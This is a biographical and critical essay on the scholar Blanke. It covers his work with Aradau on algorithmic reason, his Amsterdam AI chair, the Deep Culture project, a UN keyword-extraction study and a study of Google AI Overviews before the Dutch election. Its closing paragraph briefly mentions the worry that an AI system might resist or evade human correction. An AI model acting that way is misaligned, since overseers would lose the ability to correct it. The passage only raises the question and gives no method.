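As the experiment went on, Aradau and Blanke found it harder to tell which results came from their own choices and which from the algorithms. They compare this with the philosopher Günther Anders's account of the Hiroshima pilot Claude Eatherly. For Anders, pressing a button was such a small act within such a large system that the pilot could hardly be said to have acted, even though 200,000 people died. Aradau and Blanke concede that algorithms have caused nothing comparable, but they take from Anders the idea that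 a chain of ordinary tasks can have effects that none of the people doing them can imagine.

The sociologist Ruha Benjamin had called crime prediction programs "crime production algorithms" because they send police back to places already heavily policed. Aradau and Blanke think this is only part of the explanation, since partitioning also creates new suspicious places. Their experiment offers limited support for this view. The decision tree marked new areas, but it had learned from police records, so the new hotspots may spread the old bias further. They also could not reproduce CivicScape's full system, which used 100 neural networks for violent crime in Chicago alone, so the experiment is evidence more about the general technique than about that company's product.

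### Against alarm and technical repair

Aradau and Blanke criticise the idea of "algocracy", or rule by algorithms, which some scholars warn of. They argue that it makes algorithms look like sovereigns and hides the ordinary work of collecting, cleaning and labelling data. It also suggests a sudden break with the past, although many of the inequalities are old, and leaves little room for the people already contesting these systems.

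They are just as sceptical of technical fixes. After the information scholar Safiya Noble showed that Google searches about Black girls returned pornographic results, Google changed the results. They argue that Google treated racism as an error to correct and left the commercial logic of its rankings alone. Correcting errors also doesn't settle which errors are acceptable, because that depends on who is choosing. LinkedIn would rather miss some fake accounts than block real users, while a police force looking for a few faces in a crowd may accept many false matches.

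Aradau and Blanke make a similar criticism of explainable AI, which aims to give people understandable reasons for a system's output. A facial recognition program may highlight the parts of a face it used, but this doesn't show that the match is correct, and such images can make people trust the program too much. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who recommends models that people can interpret from the start. Rudin's proposal is also a technical remedy, and a good one for some uses, so their objection is stronger against particular technical remedies than against all of them.

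They describe three ways of challenging algorithms:

- **Friction** slows a system down or diverts it. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to recognise objects in drone footage. Google withdrew from the project but continued other AI work with the Pentagon.
- **Refusal** rejects the terms on which a system operates. Guo Bing, a Chinese law professor, sued a safari park that had replaced fingerprint checks with facial recognition. The courts told the park to delete his data, but he kept appealing because he wanted a ruling on whether it could collect such data at all.
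- **Resistance** arises within a relationship of power. Content moderators sued Facebook over the psychological harm their work had caused, and so drew attention to workers whom both the company and governments had overlooked.

On this view, accountability includes the power to say no as well as the right to an audit or an explanation. The examples show that people can sometimes use this power, but the gains were small. Aradau and Blanke write that a scene neither succeeds nor fails but continues to unfold. That describes a long political conflict fairly, but makes it hard to say what would count against their confidence in such protests.

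### Criticism of the book

In *Anti-Solutionism and Anti-Formalism in Global Algorithmic Governance Studies*, the legal scholar Rebecca Mignot-Mahdavi (2024) praised the book as an indispensable guide for international lawyers, who tend to treat technology as an object that law can fix. She also raised several objections. She took part in a forum on the book in the journal *Political Geography*, *Reading Algorithmic reason* (Bellanova, Burns and colleagues, 2024). Aradau and Blanke contributed to the forum, as did the geographer Ryan Burns, whose criticism of corporate philanthropy they had used in their chapter on humanitarian apps.

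Mignot-Mahdavi doubted that Aradau and Blanke needed the concept of algorithmic reason. To her, using a single term for so many practices seemed to revive the scientific ambition that they criticise elsewhere. The book partly answers this objection, since Aradau and Blanke say that algorithmic reason exists beside other forms, such as statistical and neoliberal reason, and does not explain everything. The concept is most useful in the chapters on policing and anomalies, where it refers to operations that a reader can follow, and much less useful in the chapter on Facebook and national borders.

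She also thought that the last part of the book falls back into "solutionism", because Aradau and Blanke look for emancipation in protest after showing how deeply algorithms shape protesters. This is too severe, since they look for openings for dispute rather than offer a solution, and they admit that neither the Google letter nor their own hackathons stopped the practices they opposed. But she is right that they hope for more from these disputes than their examples justify.

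Mignot-Mahdavi's point about ethics guidelines is stronger. Aradau and Blanke say that such guidelines lack the force of law. She replies that they can still stabilise harmful practices, and that calling them law would make them easier to contest. Much of the book supports her, since it describes ethics as a technique for governing engineers and companies. But her wider definition of law blurs the difference between a rule that a court can enforce and one that a company can quietly drop.

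Finally, she disputed the claim that algorithms transcend the division between individual and population. In her view, systems that try to know everyone in minute detail strengthen that division, and Foucault had already described this ambition. The SKYNET case supports her reading, because the programme searched a population's phone records for unusual patterns and produced one man's name.

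## The University of Amsterdam chair and the study of AI and culture, from 2019

In 2019 the University of Amsterdam was filling four new university professorships in artificial intelligence. Blanke's appointment was the third, as Amsterdam Science Park's *UvA appoints third University Professor Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported that May. The first two went to Maarten de Rijke, who works on information retrieval, and Ivana Išgum, who works on medical imaging. Blanke started on 1 August.

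As a university professor in Amsterdam, Blanke has duties across the whole institution as well as in the humanities faculty. The University of Amsterdam asked him to concentrate on the "epistemological implications of AI", meaning how AI affects knowledge and people's grounds for claiming it. The university was concerned that AI systems tend to repeat the biases in their data, and that even developers cannot follow how the systems reach their results. It also wanted him to modernise the curriculum and find partners outside academia.

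His title varies between sources. The Austrian Academy of Sciences (2024) introduced him as "Distinguished Professor" at a lecture in Vienna, while CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, has "Distinguished University Professor". Both are probably translations of the Dutch title *universiteitshoogleraar*. His University of Amsterdam profile had "University Professor" as late as March 2025, but by September 2026 the university had changed this to "Professor of Artificial Intelligence and Humanities". He had used almost the same wording earlier that year in a job advertisement, ILLC's *Postdoctoral Researcher in Critical AI, Deep Learning and Digital Cultures*. This title is therefore the safest for late 2026, although the change may be only stylistic. The profile still lists his affiliation with King's.

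### Correcting algorithms

In an undated interview with the University of Amsterdam, Blanke explained why he thinks AI needs the humanities. He mentioned a recent controversy over Twitter's photo-cropping tool. That controversy began in September 2020, so the interview probably dates from 2020 or 2021.

He described AI as a different type of intelligence that people already deal with every day, in social media timelines, film suggestions and government fraud detection. Machine learning systems derive their own rules from data, and it is often unclear how they reason. Since they make mistakes, people must be able to correct them.

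To correct a system, someone has to recognise its misjudgements, which takes knowledge of the data behind it, and those data come from human culture. Blanke gave the example of police software. Anyone who wants to free it from colonial assumptions has to know what colonialism involved and how it shows up in the records, so a programmer can't do the job alone. In his view, computer scientists mostly ask how an algorithm can perform better, while humanities researchers ask why it does what it does in a particular context.

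He made a similar argument about fake news. Historians, archivists and journalists have long checked whether sources are authentic, but the internet industry prefers to look for an algorithm to do it. Blanke would rather train everyone to assess sources. The two approaches are not really alternatives, because a large platform has to rank its posts automatically whatever its users have learned.

Humanities scholars also have uses for AI, but Blanke saw two obstacles. Their sources are seldom in a form that computers can handle, as he knew from his work on Holocaust archives. AI also generally looks for large patterns, while these scholars tend to care about small details. He called an AI suited to such details "the holy grail", and thought AI should adapt to the humanities rather than the other way round.

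Blanke wanted humanities scholars to learn some programming, and quoted the slogan "programme or be programmed", which is close to the title of a 2010 book by the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff. His own account of machine learning weakens this advice a little. The code that trains a neural network does not contain the rules the network learns, so reading the code does not reveal them. Programming is more useful for running experiments on a system, as Blanke and Aradau did with Chicago's crime records.

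### Where the errors come from

Blanke said that errors of this kind come less from the algorithms than from the data people feed them, but his three examples only partly support this.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. Blanke said its algorithm had discriminated against people with dual nationality. The Dutch data protection authority reported in July 2020 that a model for scoring the risk of applications had used Dutch or non-Dutch nationality as an indicator. The administration had also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities that it should have deleted. Both practices were unlawful, but they were separate findings. The indicator was a design choice, so better data would not have removed it. Officials also caused much of the damage without software, by applying the rules so strictly that parents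 had to repay whole sums over small mistakes.

The cropping tool fits Blanke's explanation better. He said it had failed to recognise black faces, and that a system trained mainly on white faces will do badly on others. More precisely, the tool predicted which part of a picture people would look at first, and users noticed that it often favoured white faces. Twitter's remedy in 2021 was largely to stop cropping photos automatically, so here too a design decision mattered as well as the data.

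His third example was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in September 1983 that a warning of five American missiles was a false alarm. Blanke has the main facts right, though Petrov was a lieutenant colonel, not a lieutenant. The record does not support his claim that the Soviet Union would have launched a counterattack if the algorithm had been allowed to decide. The satellite system could only give warnings, and Petrov's task was to report to superiors, who would have made the decision. The false alarm occurred because the satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches, not because of biased training data.

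Petrov's reasoning nevertheless supports Blanke's larger point. He doubted the alarm partly because he knew something about war that the system didn't, which was that a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. The benefits scandal also supports it, because a historian of migration might have objected to treating nationality as a sign of fraud before anyone collected the data. Blanke's case for the humanities is therefore stronger if errors also come from a system's design. He and Aradau take that wider view in their book, and show how the choice of features can turn a person into a suspect.

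In 2023 Mara Graziani and 15 co-authors, including Blanke, published *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, which proposes a common terminology for the technical and social sciences. People can correct a system only if they agree on what it means to understand one, but an engineer may want to trace a calculation, while a lawyer may want a reason that a defendant can challenge. Blanke is ninth in the list of authors, so it would be wrong to treat the taxonomy as his own theory.

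### Deep Culture

In April 2024 the European Research Council awarded Blanke an Advanced Grant of 2.5 million euros for a five-year project, "Deep Culture: Living with Difference in the Age of Deep Learning". Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, the technique behind ChatGPT. According to the University of Amsterdam, Blanke uses "deep culture" to mean both how deep learning affects culture and the part culture plays in deep learning. For example, a language model learns from texts that people wrote and produces texts that other people read.

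CORDIS lists three aims for the project. Research *about* deep culture translates between the vocabulary of deep learning and older concepts from history and cultural studies. Research *with* deep culture uses humanistic ideas to change deep-learning techniques. Research *beyond* deep culture contests what deep learning does to culture and makes alternatives together with the public. The team works on historical, real-time and incidental archives.

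The grant description presents Deep Culture as the first project to study "deep culture", which is true almost by definition because Blanke coined the term. The more substantial claim is that humanistic ideas can change how deep learning works. Blanke suggested what this might involve in his Vienna lecture, where he proposed tools that make marginal and non-canonical entities in digital archives visible again.

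The project's prototypes are called *Little Tools of Difference*. Deep Culture (2025) announced in December 2025 that the team had begun to develop the first of them, but did not name individual makers. The team thinks that deep learning has been driven by a "culture of uniformity", which smooths over outliers and sorts people into categories. It wants to use the same network designs for the opposite purpose. These include long short-term memory networks, which process sequences such as sentences, and convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. The idea recalls Blanke's work with Aradau on anomalies, in which a security agency treats an unusual data point as a suspect. A cultural historian may value such a point because it does not fit. Announcing the prototypes does not show that they find things other methods miss.

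Other members of the team pursue their own research. Sal Hagen proposed "digital rhythmanalysis" in 2025 with Daniël de Zeeuw and Tommaso Venturini, as a way of studying the rhythms of social media feeds that combines measurement with the researcher's own sense of them. In February 2026, Deep Culture organised a workshop with Yana Boeva of Stuttgart and Sarah Davies of Vienna on how boundaries work in turning the world into data.

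### Three ways to find a keyword

The grant partly funded the most detailed result so far, an article by Blanke and his Amsterdam colleague Chloe Papadopoulou in *Keywords in Digital Humanities* (2025). Digital humanists often use software to pick out the important words in a large collection, then base an interpretation on them. Blanke and Papadopoulou argue that a keyword is a product of the method, not a property of the text, so different methods should produce different keywords and suggest different histories.

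They tested this on United Nations documents from 1946 to 2021, including about 2,600 Security Council resolutions and about 2,550 documents from human rights bodies. After removing the shortest and longest, they had 4,321 documents with about 11.5 million words. They chose the subject because "security" and "freedom" are contested ideas that nobody has cleanly defined or separated.

The oldest of their methods, TF-IDF, goes back to the 1970s. It gives a high score to a word that is frequent in one document and rare in the others. The standard formula is tf × ln(N/df), where tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, N is the number of documents and df is the number that contain the word. A word in all 4,321 documents scores zero, because ln(1) = 0, while each occurrence of a word found in only one document adds ln(4,321), or about 8.4, to its score. The scanning error "wy"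 came out as a top keyword because such errors also appear in few documents.

KeyBERT uses BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, to represent the document and each candidate word as points in a space of meanings. It then selects the words closest to the document. The geometry resembles that of the vector space model in Blanke's Glasgow thesis, but the positions reflect context as well as word counts.

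For the third method, Blanke and Papadopoulou trained a smaller network to classify documents as concerning either security or human rights. Its attention mechanism gives more weight to the words that help most with this classification, and they used the words with the highest weights as keywords.

They then used each method's top 500 keywords in a decision tree to assign every document to one of the two collections. At each step, the tree splits the documents on the word that leaves the least mixed groups. If a share p of a group concerns security, the group's Gini impurity is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², which is 0 for a uniform group and 0.5 for an evenly mixed one.

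| Method | Keywords from a resolution on Kashmir | Documents the tree misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | chester, fleet, administrator | 441 |
| KeyBERT | procedure, council, pakistan | 11 |
| Attention | line, final, order | 10 |

The resolution concerned a ceasefire line between India and Pakistan, with Fleet Admiral Chester Nimitz as a mediator. TF-IDF extracted the admiral's first name but not India. KeyBERT captured the diplomatic procedure but not the border conflict, while attention picked out "line". This is a small example of the problem Blanke had described in his interview, since KeyBERT is good at identifying the general theme and attention at identifying telling details.

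The three methods produced very different keywords. Only one word, "treasurer", was in the top 500 of all three. Blanke and Papadopoulou also report that over 90% of the keywords were unique to one method, and that attention and KeyBERT agreed on about 60%. These figures cannot both describe shares of the lists. If two lists of 500 had 300 words in common, at most 900 of the 1,200 distinct keywords across the three lists, or 75%, could be unique to one method, so the 60% must measure something else.

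Their conclusion that TF-IDF should no longer be the default is less well supported. The attention network was trained on the same two labels that the tree had to predict, and Blanke and Papadopoulou guided KeyBERT with a separate list of important words for each collection. TF-IDF used neither the labels nor the lists, so the test was easier for the other two methods. The examples from individual documents are better evidence against TF-IDF.

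Blanke and Papadopoulou interpret the errors as a sign of how close security and human rights are at the UN. Some errors do suggest this, such as a Security Council resolution on apartheid and refugees that the tree misclassified as a human rights document. But seven of the ten errors with attention keywords were documents that bad scanning had made almost illegible. The tree also separated thousands of documents with ten or 11 mistakes, so the two collections were easy to tell apart. It may have done this using the standard form of a resolution rather than an idea of security.

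The same caution applies to their attempt to group the keywords. They found more than 180 clusters in the security documents and more than 120 in the human rights documents, although they had expected the opposite. They read this as support for the political scientist Didier Bigo, who argues that security becomes a single heading for many different problems. Most clusters contained only one keyword, however, so the counts may reflect the sensitivity of the method more than the content of the documents. The article is most convincing on its original question, because a historian who saw only one of the three lists would get a different picture of the UN.

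### Google's answers before an election

In October 2025, the Deep Culture team worked with one other collaborator and the current affairs programme *Nieuwsuur* to study Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. They examined the summaries for political searches before the Dutch general election of 29 October. The public broadcaster NOS covered the results. The team announced the study collectively, so Blanke's own contribution is unknown.

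The answers to general political questions most often named the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, the liberal D66 and the conservative-liberal VVD, though naming a party did not necessarily mean recommending it. Smaller parties came up much less often. The team concluded that larger parties often benefit, but size does not fully explain the results. D66 had won nine of the 150 seats at the previous election, while the far-right PVV, which had won 37, was not among the three parties named most.

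Google changed its use of AI Overviews three times during the campaign, turning them on, off and on again. Two voters who entered the same question a few weeks apart could therefore see quite different pages. This finding is stronger than the count of party names because it does not depend on what a fair share of mentions would be.

In the same month, the AP compared the voting advice of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok with that of established online voting aids, DutchNews.nl (2025) reported. The chatbots put either the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases. D66 and the VVD, which were prominent in Google's summaries, were much less often the first choice. In both studies, AI systems gave voters an uneven picture, but different parties gained, so neither study supports a general claim that AI favours the left, the right or the largest parties.

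### The journal and Blanke's view of AI's dangers

Blanke and Georgina Born of University College London also founded the journal *Cambridge Forum on AI: Culture and Society*. Beth Coleman of the University of Toronto has since joined them as an editor. The journal is free to read and publishes themed issues of research about AI and research that uses AI as a method. One of its early calls for papers, *CFP for Special Issue @Cambridge Forum for AI*, was for empirical work on AI ethics, with Paula Helm and Selin Gerlek of Amsterdam as guest editors. According to Cambridge University Press, the journal's editorial policy is to question the term "artificial intelligence" even while using it.

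Speaking of sophisticated machine systems at the launch, Blanke said the aim was to find ways to "harness their positive impact while minimising their negative effect", according to Cambridge University Press' *Inspiring cross-disciplinary conversations, introducing Cambridge Forum*. The remark is too general to show a position on regulation, and the publisher gave law and governance to a sister journal with other editors.

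He was more specific about danger in his Amsterdam interview. He set aside science fiction's robots that take over the world and discussed systems already in use. His only example of a possible catastrophe was the Petrov case, where the threat came from an error that people might have acted on, not from a machine with aims of its own. His solution was to have a person who can overrule the system. That works only if the person has time to think, has information the system lacks and has the authority to refuse. Researchers who worry about losing control of advanced AI also ask whether a system might resist or evade correction, and the Petrov case does not help answer that question.
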